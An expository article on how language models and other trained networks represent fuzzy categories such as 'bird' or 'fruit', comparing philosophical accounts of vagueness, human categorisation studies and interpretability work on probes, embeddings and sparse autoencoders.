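# How learned AI systems represent concepts with fuzzy boundaries, and how predictable they are on borderline cases

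## Fuzzy concepts, learned representations and what "predictable" means

A fuzzy concept has clear members, clear non-members and cases in between that competent people find doubtful. Examples are "tall", "heap", "vehicle", "old", "hateful" and "harmful". Nobody hesitates to say whether a man of 2 metres or 1.5 metres is tall, but many people hesitate over a man of 1.8 metres. Philosophers call this vagueness, and its best-known puzzle, the paradox of the heap, goes back to Eubulides of Miletus around 400 BCE. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, so by repetition a single grain should make a heap too, which it plainly doesn't.

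AI systems now routinely apply concepts with fuzzy boundaries. A content filter has to separate hateful posts from merely rude ones, and a chatbot has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers usually train a neural network on examples rather than write out a complete boundary, and the network develops an internal representation that separates one group from the other. We can then ask what that representation looks like, and whether someone who has measured it can predict what the system will do with a borderline case.

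### What makes a case borderline

In a truly borderline case, the doubt comes from the concept, not from missing facts about the item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, check a weight-for-height chart. As long as some further inquiry could settle the question, the boy is only a relative borderline case, and the doubt is ordinary ignorance. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry could settle it, and we can learn about the concept only from absolute cases. An AI filter that receives one line of a conversation may lack the context that would show the line to be a joke between friends. A researcher who tests the filter on a mix of such items and absolute borderline cases will attribute to the concept some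 doubt that came from missing information.

Ambiguity differs from vagueness. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring, of any age, or it can mean a young person, and a speaker can say which meaning they intend. But even after they choose "young person", it remains unclear whether a sixteen-year-old counts. Declaring that "child" means "under eighteen" would not make that its literal meaning; listeners would take it as a special usage for a special purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the competing meanings are very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. On either account, a word or two of context is enough to show which "bat" is meant, but settling exactly who counts as "tall" requires a stipulated number.

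Low typicality is easy to mistake for doubtful membership. Typicality is how good an example of a category an item is, and psychologists have collected human ratings of it for decades. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, yet anyone who knows what a penguin is will agree that it is one. An elevator, however, is a borderline case of a vehicle. In an experiment that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites, people disagreed with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and some contradicted their own earlier answers. If a model's hesitation over elevators is a fault at all, it is a different fault from hesitation over penguins.

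Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, gave forty native English speakers at Cambridge an online questionnaire that asked them to pick out the objects that fitted a vague description, such as the withered leaves. The objects formed series that ran smoothly from one extreme to the other, shuffled to hide the purpose. Participants stopped applying the word somewhere in the doubtful region, and different people stopped at different points. If they had treated tiny differences as irrelevant, as the heap paradox requires, they should have applied it to the whole series. In a second experiment, the verdict on the same borderline item depended on whether it looked more like the clear positives or the clear negatives around it. The participants were all students between 18 and 26, a group that Huang chose to keep individual differences small, so the general population may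 well vary more. An evaluator who scores a model against a single right answer in the doubtful region is holding it to a standard that people do not meet.

The borderline region of a fuzzy concept has no sharp beginning either. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can name the minute at which it starts. So a researcher who assembles a set of "borderline items", often by taking those on which human raters split, has already drawn a line that isn't part of the concept. Many concepts also involve more than one scale. "Tall" needs only a cut-off on height, but applying "intelligent" requires deciding which abilities count and how much weight each one gets. Two people can share every cut-off and still disagree because they weigh the abilities differently. "Harmful" and "deceptive" look much more like "intelligent" than like "tall" in this respect.

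### Membership by degrees

The standard mathematical treatment uses a fuzzy set, in which a membership function μ assigns each item x a degree of membership μ(x) anywhere from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary set allows only 0 and 1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science builds such a function for "tall" by assuming that the threshold for tallness follows a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man's degree of membership is the probability that his height exceeds the threshold, which is 0.16 at 175 cm, 0.5 at 180 cm, 0.84 at 185 cm and 0.98 at 190 cm. The graph is a smooth S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.

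The numbers on such a curve can be read as probabilities or as degrees of truth. The French mathematician Émile Borel, who proposed curves of this kind in 1907, read them as probabilities that reflect how speakers vary. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh and others developed in the second half of the century, reads them as degrees of truth. The two readings can give different values for combined statements. Under the usual fuzzy rule, "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, so if Donald is bald to degree 0.5, then "Donald is bald and not bald" is also true to degree 0.5. The probability of that contradiction would be 0. Critics also object to the fuzzy rule for "or", which takes the higher of the two values. "He is tall or of average height" is safer to assert than either half, but the rule gives it the same value as its higher half. A classifier's output of 0.6 is ambiguous in a similar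 way. It could be a degree of truth, the share of people who would say yes, or something about the training data that corresponds to neither.

Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary but that nobody can know where it is. Williamson argues that the boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word, which makes it about as hard to compute as the weather months ahead.

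Supervaluationists hold that a vague word can be made precise in many ways, each with its own exact cut-off, and that a sentence is true only if it is true under all of them. On this view, "he is tall or he is not tall" is true, but "he is tall", said of a man who is 1.8 metres tall, is neither true nor false.

Trained networks give both ideas a concrete form. A network that always outputs its higher-scoring label has a sharp boundary, and parts of it can be traced with enough computation. A collection of separately trained networks somewhat resembles a collection of sharpenings. The resemblance is limited because nothing guarantees that a competent speaker would accept the boundary a network has learned.

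### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them layer by layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are the layer's activations for that input. In mid-sized language models, a layer commonly produces 4,096 numbers for each word or word fragment, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Inputs that the network handles similarly tend to lie near one another in this space.

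A direction is a line in this space along which the presence of a concept varies. One simple way to find the direction for "bird" is to average the activations for many sentences about birds and subtract the average for sentences about other things. The result, w, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The score for a new input with activations a is w·a, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. It is high if the input lies far along the bird direction.

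A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from activations. The commonest kind adds a constant b to the score and squeezes the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. With a cut-off of one half, it is the set of points where w·a + b = 0. An item's margin is its distance from the boundary, which for this probe is the absolute value of w·a + b divided by the length of w. The larger the margin, the further the item can move in any direction in activation space without changing its label. If people tend to be less sure about items with smaller margins, an overseer could use margins to identify risky inputs before the system labels them, and perhaps send those to a person.

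There are two difficulties with that "if". The first is that a probe shows that the activations contain information about birds, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add some multiple of w to the activations in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes. The second is that the probe's boundary may lie in a different place from the boundary of the system's final behaviour. The final cut-off depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out for classifiers in general. The operator of a children's website might block posts that the network gives a probability of 0.2, while the operator of a research archive using the same network might allow posts at 0.8.

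### Four tests of predictability

"Predictable" can mean several things, and a model may pass one test and fail the next.

The weakest requirement for predictability is stability, meaning that the same model gives the same verdict when someone rewords the input or samples the answer again. Language models usually generate text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the verdict can change even when the question doesn't. Rewording is a harder test because it exposes models that react to phrasing rather than content.

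Agreement measures whether different models classify the same item the same way. If several independently built systems all classify an elevator as a vehicle, an overseer can reasonably guess that the next one will too. But models may agree only because their training data overlap, so high agreement doesn't prove that they draw the boundary in the right place.

Human match is the degree to which a model's answers agree with people's. In the weaker form, the model gives the majority's answer, and in the stronger form, its answers vary as people's do. If 60 per cent of raters find a remark hateful, a model that always labels it hateful matches the majority, but only a model whose answers divide about 60 to 40 matches the spread. The match also depends on who the raters are, since a sixteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old apply "old" differently and neither is mistaken.

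In the most demanding test, a researcher measures a quantity in the model's activations, such as an item's margin, and uses it to predict how the model will classify new borderline items. Success on clear cases is weak evidence, because anyone can predict those without examining the network. The forecast should be more accurate than a guess based on the item's text and human ratings of it.

Raw percentages of agreement can flatter. Suppose two filters each flag 10 posts in 100 as hateful, and 5 of those posts are the same. They agree on 90 posts of the 100, which sounds excellent. But two filters that flagged 10 per cent at random would agree on 82 by luck: 1 that both flag and 81 that both pass, on average. Kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e,

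κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The two filters get (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44.

### Precise clusters, unstable edges

Researchers disagree about whether learned concepts should be predictable in borderline cases. One of the clearest statements of the dispute is a set of comments on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The update is part of a yearly series on how to align AI, that is, how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. The plan has not changed much since. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) summarizes it as understanding abstraction well enough to interpret a network reliably, then searching the network's internal concepts for a good target and pointing the system at it. The hope is that networks learn natural abstractions, high-level concepts that very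 different learners would all arrive at because the world groups things that way. If "tree" is such a concept, and with luck "what humans value" is too, then developers can find the target inside the network without having to define it.

One commenter under *The Plan 2022 Update* granted that a system would learn about trees but doubted that this would help, because avoiding disaster might depend on details like whether a palm is a tree or whether a copse counts as full of trees. The reply was that definitions are the wrong way to think about word meaning. Words point to clusters, and defining a word means carving up the clusters with flat cuts, which loses information and handles edge cases badly. This picture comes from an older essay, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, in which every object is a point in an imaginary space of properties. On this view, "feathered flying things" is a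 good enough definition of birds even though penguins don't fly, because it only has to lead the listener to the right cluster.

An earlier exchange on the forum had put the point in statistical terms. One commenter noted that a Gaussian cluster, a bell curve in one or more dimensions, has many outlying points and no edge, yet two exact parameters describe it, the mean and the variance. The commenter argued that the category "tree" is also precise, despite doubtful cases such as logs, saplings, acorns, bushes and petrified trees. The other party agreed about Gaussians but denied that all data resemble them. For example, points might be spread evenly over an L made of three equal squares, where the L is really two rectangles laid end to side. The L could be an upright bar with a square at its foot, or a flat bar with a square on top of one end. Both readings fit the data perfectly but assign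 the corner square to different rectangles, and no amount of further data would decide between them.

That commenter then made a testable prediction. If two networks were trained on different datasets, preferably with different architectures, their tree-detecting units would often give considerably different readings of how much of a tree an edge case is. The readings would depend on the training data, the architecture and possibly even the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting numbers for training.

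A later comment on *The Plan 2022 Update* went further, suggesting as an intuition that most of the risk of misalignment arises at the boundaries of learned clusters. Small variations in a cluster are harmless in themselves, the commenter wrote, but its fuzzy boundary is large, perhaps larger still in many dimensions, and acting requires drawing a line somewhere within it. The commenter gave two reasons for this view. People misunderstand each other in much the same way when their clusters have slightly different shapes, and boundary cases seem to be exactly what one cannot reliably learn from data or test. The first reason is only an analogy. The second overstates the difficulty, since researchers can collect borderline items and human verdicts on them, though never all of them. Another commenter in the thread suggested measuring how natural a concept is by how little an ensemble of comparable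 models disagrees about it.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. A cluster can have an exact centre even if different models classify the cases near its edge differently. The two sides still dispute how much these classifications vary and whether anything important depends on them.

### Two Gaussians, worked through

Let items differ in a single quantity x. Class one has a mean of −2 and class two a mean of +2, both have a variance of 1, and both are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item belongs to class two is

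P = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x))

with the boundary at x = 0. Now take a second model whose boundary lies at 0.2, so that x − 0.2 replaces x in the formula.

| x | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The two models are indistinguishable at the centre of class two but give opposite answers everywhere between x = 0 and x = 0.2. An ordinary accuracy test would barely separate them, since the first is right on 97.7 per cent of items and the second on 97.5 per cent. They agree on 98.9 per cent of all items (kappa 0.98), but on only 82 per cent (kappa 0.64) of those within 0.5 of zero, which make up about 6 per cent of the total.

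The example also shows that the tests can give different results. If each model outputs its more likely label, then at x = 0.1 each always repeats its own answer, but the two always disagree. If each samples its answer according to its probability, the first model repeats its own answer only 52 per cent of the time. The item in the last row, at x = 5, is like the penguin. It lies three standard deviations from the centre of its class, so it is highly atypical, but it clearly belongs to the class. Distance from the centre and distance from the boundary are therefore different measurements, and a researcher who finds one in a network has not necessarily found the other.

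The shift of 0.2 could arise even if both models learned exactly the same clusters. The second model's boundary would move to 0.2 if class one was 2.2 times as common in its training data, or if it accepted items into class two only above a probability of 0.69. Both sides of the LessWrong dispute would then be right, because the means and variances are identical but the boundary differs. Sampling error is an unlikely source of the shift in one dimension. With 1,000 examples per class, the estimated midpoint between the means is typically off by about 0.02, and two models commonly differ by 0.2 only when samples are as small as 25 per class.

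### Does it get worse in high dimensions?

A similar calculation can test the commenter's hunch about dimensions. The class means are still 4 apart and the variance is still 1, but the items now vary in 4,096 dimensions, and the difference between the means is estimated from 1,000 examples of each class. Each coordinate of the estimate has an error variance of 0.002. Over 4,096 coordinates, the squared errors add up to about 8.2, compared with a true squared distance of 16. The cosine between the estimated and true directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if perpendicular) is then 4/√24.2, or about 0.81.

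A classifier that uses the estimated direction is right on about 95 per cent of items, compared with 97.7 per cent for one that uses the true direction. Two such classifiers, each fitted to its own 1,000 examples per class, have estimated directions with a cosine of about 0.66 between them and disagree on roughly 7 per cent of all items. On items exactly on the true boundary, they agree half the time, as often as they would by chance. Each classifier misclassifies about 3 in 1,000 items that are level with the centre of their class along the true direction. So the hunch holds in this setting. Every coordinate of the cluster is estimated closely and clear cases are classified reliably, but classifications at the boundary are close to random.

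The calculation's assumptions favor the hunch, however. The cosine rises to 0.997 with 100,000 examples per class, or with the original 1,000 if the items vary in only 50 of the dimensions. Activations in real networks do tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. The calculation also places both classifiers in one shared space, whereas two separately trained networks each build their own. This could make them agree less on borderline cases, or no less if natural abstractions exist. Early evidence on whether they exist was thin. A participant in the thread under *The Plan 2022 Update* reported that attempts to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, had basically failed, but that a local version had worked quite well in an image-generating network.

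Borderline cases of "tree" can differ from those in the Gaussian model, where an edge case is a point midway between two centres. A petrified tree is made of stone but has the shape of a trunk and often its rings, so whether it counts as a tree depends on how much weight shape gets relative to material. This vagueness is like that of "intelligent", which involves several scales, rather than that of "tall", which involves a single cut-off. More photographs of living oaks would locate the centre of the tree cluster more precisely without settling how to weigh shape against material, and two networks could weigh them differently however much data each had.

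## Everyday categories in language models: birds, furniture and fruit

Psychologists measured the fuzziness of everyday categories such as "bird", "furniture" and "fruit" decades before anyone built a language model. Their data include typicality ratings and measures of how often people disagree with each other and contradict themselves. A model's behaviour can be compared with all of these.

### Human ratings and reversals

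Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, had 209 American students rate items from ten categories, including fruit, bird, vehicle and furniture. Each category had 50 to 60 items, and the scale ran from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example or not a member). The average ratings from two random halves of the students correlated at 0.97 or higher. Typicality is therefore among the more reliable measures in psychology, and noise in the human ratings can't explain a model's failure to match them.

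Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what makes an item typical of its category. They asked 400 students to write down the attributes of everyday things, 20 from each of six categories. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. Items with high scores were also the ones people had rated as typical. Chairs and sofas share many attributes with other furniture, while telephones share few. Their lists run from best to worst example, with the elevator last among the vehicles, and the tomato and the olive last among the fruit.

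On Rosch's scale, a 7 for "olive" as a fruit could mean either that an olive is a very bad example of a fruit or that it isn't a fruit at all. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked about membership directly. Thirty Princeton students answered yes or no to 540 pairs such as apple–fruit, then repeated the task in a second session, while a separate group rated typicality. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their answers on items of that kind between sessions.

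*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, overall, 17 per cent of answers in the Princeton data went against the majority and 12 per cent changed over the month between sessions. A replication in 2006 found 19 and 10 per cent. These averages include many easy pairs. On borderline items, people changed their minds up to 22 per cent of the time, according to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*.

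These rates give a baseline for judging how much models disagree. If a share q of people give the minority answer on an item, two people picked at random disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). When q averages 17 per cent, two people disagree on between 17 and 28 per cent of the items. The figure is 28 if q is the same for every item, and it falls towards 17 if people split almost evenly on some items and agree on the rest. Two models that disagreed on a fifth of the same items would be within the range expected for two Princeton students.

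The 12 per cent reversal rate is below that range, so people agree with themselves more than they agree with each other. Some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences in how individuals use the word. Two of the tests of predictability therefore conflict. A model that sampled its answers to match the crowd's split on every item would pass the stronger form of human match, but it would reverse itself on 17 to 28 per cent of the pairs, more than people do.

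### What changes when people change their minds

When someone changes their mind about whether an olive is a fruit, the obvious explanation is that their cut-off for membership moved. Verheyen and colleagues tested whether something else changes too. Sixty first-year students in Leuven judged 132 pairs twice, a month apart, and most of the items were borderline. For fish, sports and tools, the students changed 16 per cent of their answers, counting switches to or from "unknown". At least one student changed their answer on all but eight of the pairs, and those eight were all clear members, such as goldfish, swimming and hammer.

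The researchers fitted a model in which each item has a score β on some criterion and each person has a threshold θ. The chance that a person says yes rises along an S-shaped curve as β − θ increases. The model allowed two groups of people, each with its own β values, because one person may think of sports as competitive games while another thinks of physical effort. Chess scores high on the first criterion and hiking on the second. For at least one of the six categories tested, 73 per cent of the students fell into a different group the second time, which would not happen if only their thresholds had changed.

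So a person can reverse a judgement about category membership because their cut-off has moved or because their criterion has changed. A single direction in a network can represent the order of the items, which stays the same when only the cut-off moves. A change of criterion reorders the items, so an overseer trying to read membership from an item's position on that direction can't tell which order the system will use.

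Typicality is a good guide to membership, but an imperfect one. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the Princeton items and found that average typicality correlated at 0.89 with the share of people who said yes. After a correction for differences between categories, he fitted the equation

z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

where z is the share of yes answers converted to a position on a bell curve (0 means 50 per cent) and typicality runs up to 10. By this equation, opinion splits evenly at a typicality of about 5.1. The share saying yes passes 5 per cent at about 2.2 and 95 per cent at about 8.0, so the doubtful region covers more than half of the scale. Of the 482 items, 324 fell inside it. The correlation there was still 0.85 between the predicted and the actual share of yes answers.

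Tomatoes and olives got more yes answers as fruit than their typicality predicts, while whales, porpoises and seals got fewer as fish. Items rated between 5 and 6 for typicality as fish had yes rates from 20 to 90 per cent. Hampton suggested that people give more weight to appearance when rating typicality than when deciding membership. He also noticed that orange juice scored too high on typicality as a fruit, fever as a disease and autumn as a weather phenomenon. Each is strongly associated with its category but is the wrong kind of thing to belong to it. A language model that learns from which words appear together could confuse association with membership in the same way.

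### Clusters that match human categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of these human data with the internal representations of language models. They digitized the classic ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories and examined more than 40 models, most of them with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models included Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, but no closed systems such as GPT-5 or Claude, because the method needs access to a model's internal numbers.

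Most of the models were decoders, which predict the next word from the words before it, as chatbots do. A few were encoders, such as BERT, which read a whole passage in both directions and produce a representation of it. The researchers took two kinds of representation for each item. The static embedding is the fixed list of numbers that a model looks up for a word, or for each fragment of a word, before it uses any context. The contextual representation is taken from a later layer as the model processes a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin."

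They then sorted the items with k-means, a procedure that places K centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes. K was the number of human categories. To compare the resulting clusters with the human ones, they used adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (observed information − chance information) / (maximum information − chance information)

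Information here means how much one can infer from an item's cluster about the category people assign it. As with kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The match averaged about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, did about as well as the best layers of modern models. Much of the grouping into birds, fruit and furniture can evidently come from which words appear near each other. The grouping also forms early in training. In OLMo-7B, whose developers published snapshots from training, the match rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then improved slowly, while the best layer moved from layer 29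 to layer 23.

The absolute scores of 0.45 and 0.55 are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. The appendix table for static embeddings lists BERT-large at 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 on the three data sets, and most of the decoders below 0.15, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The table also contains negative values for normalized mutual information, which can't go below zero. The findings that models beat chance and that BERT does unusually well hold either way.

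Clustering can't establish Shani and colleagues' conclusion that the models capture human category boundaries. K-means assigns each item to the nearest of several clusters, so it tests whether robins are grouped with sparrows rather than sofas, but not where the bird category ends. It also has to put each word in exactly one cluster, whereas Rosch and Mervis list the tomato under both fruit and vegetables and the tank under both vehicles and weapons. A model that correctly placed the tomato exactly halfway between fruit and vegetables would score lower for doing so.

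### Typicality inside the clusters

To study typicality, the researchers measured the cosine between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". They checked whether more typical items had higher cosines using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). The captions of their result tables describe a slightly different measurement, the cosine between an item and the centre of its cluster.

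| Static embeddings | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

In their main text, Shani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.38 for BERT, which comes from the smallest of their three sets. That set has only 48 items, so the uncertainty runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6, and BERT's correlations on the other two sets are lower. Most decoders stay below 0.15, a correlation that accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the human ranking. Size doesn't help much, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama does worse than Word2Vec on all three sets.

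The researchers also report that, across model families, the layers that are best at separating categories are worst at preserving typicality. Their tables support a weaker claim. The drop is large for the encoders at the top of the table. BERT's correlation with typicality falls from 0.38 at the static embedding to −0.12 at the best clustering layer on the smallest set, and from 0.28 to 0.15 on the largest. But among the 30 models with results for both points, the correlation falls for 21 on the smallest set, 18 on the Princeton set and only 15 on the largest, where it rises for 13 and stays the same for 2. Phi-2's correlation rises from −0.06 to 0.33 on the smallest set. There may be a trade-off in some encoders, but most of the correlations in decoders are so close to zero at both points that there was little typicality to lose.

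A further comparison concerns efficiency. Shani and colleagues score a set of clusters as

L = complexity + β × distortion

with β = 1. Complexity is the number of bits that identify an item's cluster (3.3 bits for ten equal clusters), and distortion is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster. Lower is better. Clusters drawn from the models always beat the human categories, and the researchers infer that models compress aggressively while people keep richer concepts. But k-means chooses its clusters precisely so as to make the distortion small, while nobody fitted the human categories to a model's embeddings. The human categories start at a disadvantage, and their loss says little about human concepts. Nor did L predict general ability: over 13 models its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero.

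The experiments did not examine how models such as Llama answer questions like whether an olive is a fruit. The typicality correlations measure only how closely the models' embeddings match human judgments. The stability, agreement and predictability of the models' answers remain untested for these categories.

### Does the cosine miss the gradation?

The weak correlations could mean either that language models' categories aren't graded or that they are graded but cosine similarity doesn't detect their gradation.

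Cosine similarity can fail to reflect typicality even when an embedding encodes it. Suppose an embedding had two coordinates, one for being about birds and one for typicality, with "bird" at (3, 0), "robin" at (3, 1) and "penguin" at (3, −1). The cosine with "bird" is 3/√10, or about 0.95, for both "robin" and "penguin", although the second coordinate separates them perfectly. The embeddings of real category names also encode information unrelated to the categories' members, such as how common and how abstract the word is, and all of it affects the cosine.

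Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance score adds up a fixed weight for each attribute an item has, which is the same calculation as a probe's w·a. If a network represents attributes such as "has legs" or "you sit on it" linearly, some direction will encode this score, but the vector for the word "furniture" may not point in that direction.

Pooling the categories may also have lowered the correlations. In the results for Rosch's 552 items, the tables mark a correlation of 0.084 as statistically significant and one of 0.082 as not significant. The threshold falls there if all 552 items go into a single calculation, so the researchers seem to have ranked birds, fruit and furniture together. Suppose a model ordered every category perfectly by typicality, but its cosines ran from 0.50 to 0.60 for birds, from 0.20 to 0.30 for furniture, and so on through ten categories of equal size without overlap.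 The pooled rank correlation would be 1/10. This case is extreme, but many decoders scored close to that. Hampton found a milder version of the problem in the human data, where categories had different cut-off points, and corrected for it. Pooling is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because Word2Vec scored 0.35 to 0.44 under the same method, and Shani and colleagues also describe the relationships in their plots of selected single categories as modest.

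Splitting words into pieces may also lower the decoders' scores. Llama and Phi models split the items into 2.2 or 2.3 pieces on average, so the static embedding for "honeydew" is the average of its pieces' embeddings, before any layer has combined them into a representation of the whole word. But the researchers report that token counts didn't correlate with their results, and Gemma still scores well below BERT even though it splits words no more than BERT does.

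In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) independently checked what static embeddings contain by comparing those of Gemma-3 models (1, 12 and 27 billion parameters) with survey ratings of 301 words. About 24 people rated each word on each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. To find the direction for kind–cruel, the researchers subtracted one embedding from the other in each of ten pairs of opposites, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them. Each word's score was the cosine between its embedding and that direction. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave a similar pattern with somewhat weaker correlations.

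The static embeddings of decoder models do hold graded, human-like information, and a direction built from contrasts can recover it. The comparison with typicality is loose, because "peace" and "thief" are much further apart on a scale from good to bad than a robin and a penguin are in how typical they are as birds, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get. The study also excluded every word that the model splits into fragments. The result suggests that the cosine to a category name is a poor measure of typicality, but it doesn't show that a better measure would find it. A direct test would fit a direction to typicality ratings for some categories and test it on categories left out of the fitting. Holding out whole categories matters because embeddings have thousands of coordinates, enough to fit a few hundred ratings by chance.

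Kozlowski and colleagues also showed that the model uses these directions. They shifted a word's embedding along one scale, by 35 per cent of the embedding's length, and prompted the model to choose which of two opposites it associated with the word. Shifting "winter" towards "beautiful" also moved the model's answers towards "kind". These side effects grew with the cosine between the two scales' directions, and averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the 1-billion-parameter model. An intervention on one scale could therefore push a word near the middle of another scale to the other side.

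### Categories as vectors and polytopes

Methods like these depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space. For opposites such as kind and cruel, subtracting one representation from the other gives a direction, but "bird" has no opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the hypothesis to such categories, using an argument that treats membership as all-or-nothing.

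A language model scores each possible next word y by multiplying its final activations h with an output vector g for that word. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of two words is

log P(y₁)/P(y₂) = h·(g₁ − g₂)

Adding t times a vector v to the activations changes the log ratio by t × v·(g₁ − g₂). If v represents "bird" and nothing else, adding it should make every bird word more likely relative to every non-bird word, but it shouldn't make "robin" more likely relative to "penguin". So v·g must be the same for all bird words. By the same reasoning, it must be the same for all non-bird words, and a suitable choice of origin sets that value to 0.

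Under this theory, an ideal "bird" vector gives only two readings, on and off. A vector that gave a higher reading for robins than for penguins would not meet the definition, because increasing "bird" would also increase typicality. The theory starts from a set of words that have the attribute, so someone must decide whether "olive" belongs in the fruit set before measuring anything. Park and colleagues took more than 900 such sets from WordNet, a database that organizes words into a tree of meanings, and tested the theory on Gemma and Llama 3 models.

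A choice among several categories corresponds to a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. For mammal, bird, fish and reptile, the four vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. An activation halfway between the bird and fish corners most naturally means that the next word could be either a bird word or a fish word. This is uncertainty about the text rather than about how to classify a creature that is half bird and half fish. The step from "animal" to "bird" is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, so a model can shift probability from fish to birds without changing the overall probability of animals.

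In a real network, the products for different birds won't be exactly equal. The differences could be estimation error or the typicality that the theory leaves out, and correlating them with Rosch's ratings within each category would help to tell which. But the way Park's group prepares the data may make typicality harder to detect. They first whiten the space, which means stretching and rotating it so that words vary equally in all directions and no two directions correlate. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened their embeddings in this way, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about a fifth. They argue that the overlaps between directions reflect real associations in human judgement, so removing them to get cleaner concepts also removes some of the human gradation.

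### Sparse autoencoders and the strength of a feature

All of these methods start with a concept that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for concepts that the network itself may be using. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, called features. For activations a, the strength of feature j is

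f_j = max(0, w_j·a + b_j)

and the rebuilt activations are the sum of each strength times that feature's direction, plus a constant. A common form of training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilding plus a penalty λ times the sum of all strengths. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is active, and if these are all about birds they label it "bird".

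Such a feature resembles a degree of membership, since it is zero for most things and rises continuously for the rest, but the point where it reaches zero depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Take a single feature of length 1 and an input that contains an amount s of it. Training favors the strength f that minimizes (s − f)² + λf, where λ is the researcher's setting. That strength is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, an item with s = 0.3 gets a strength of 0.1 and counts as a weak member. With λ = 0.8, the same item gets zero, although the network under study has not changed. The point where a feature switches off is therefore weak evidence about where the category ends in the network itself.

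The penalty can also keep a feature at zero on clear members of its category. Suppose the activations for "penguin" are the sum of a general bird direction and a penguin direction, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Rebuilding them with two features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along the sum rebuilds them equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. If penguins are common enough in the data to get their own feature in the dictionary, training favours the single feature, and the general "bird" feature stays at zero for penguins. Researchers call this feature absorption. The species that people write about most would be the most likely to get their own features, so the general feature could be zero for very typical birds but active for obscure ones. An overseer who read its strength as a degree of membership would give penguins the same score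 as things that aren't birds.

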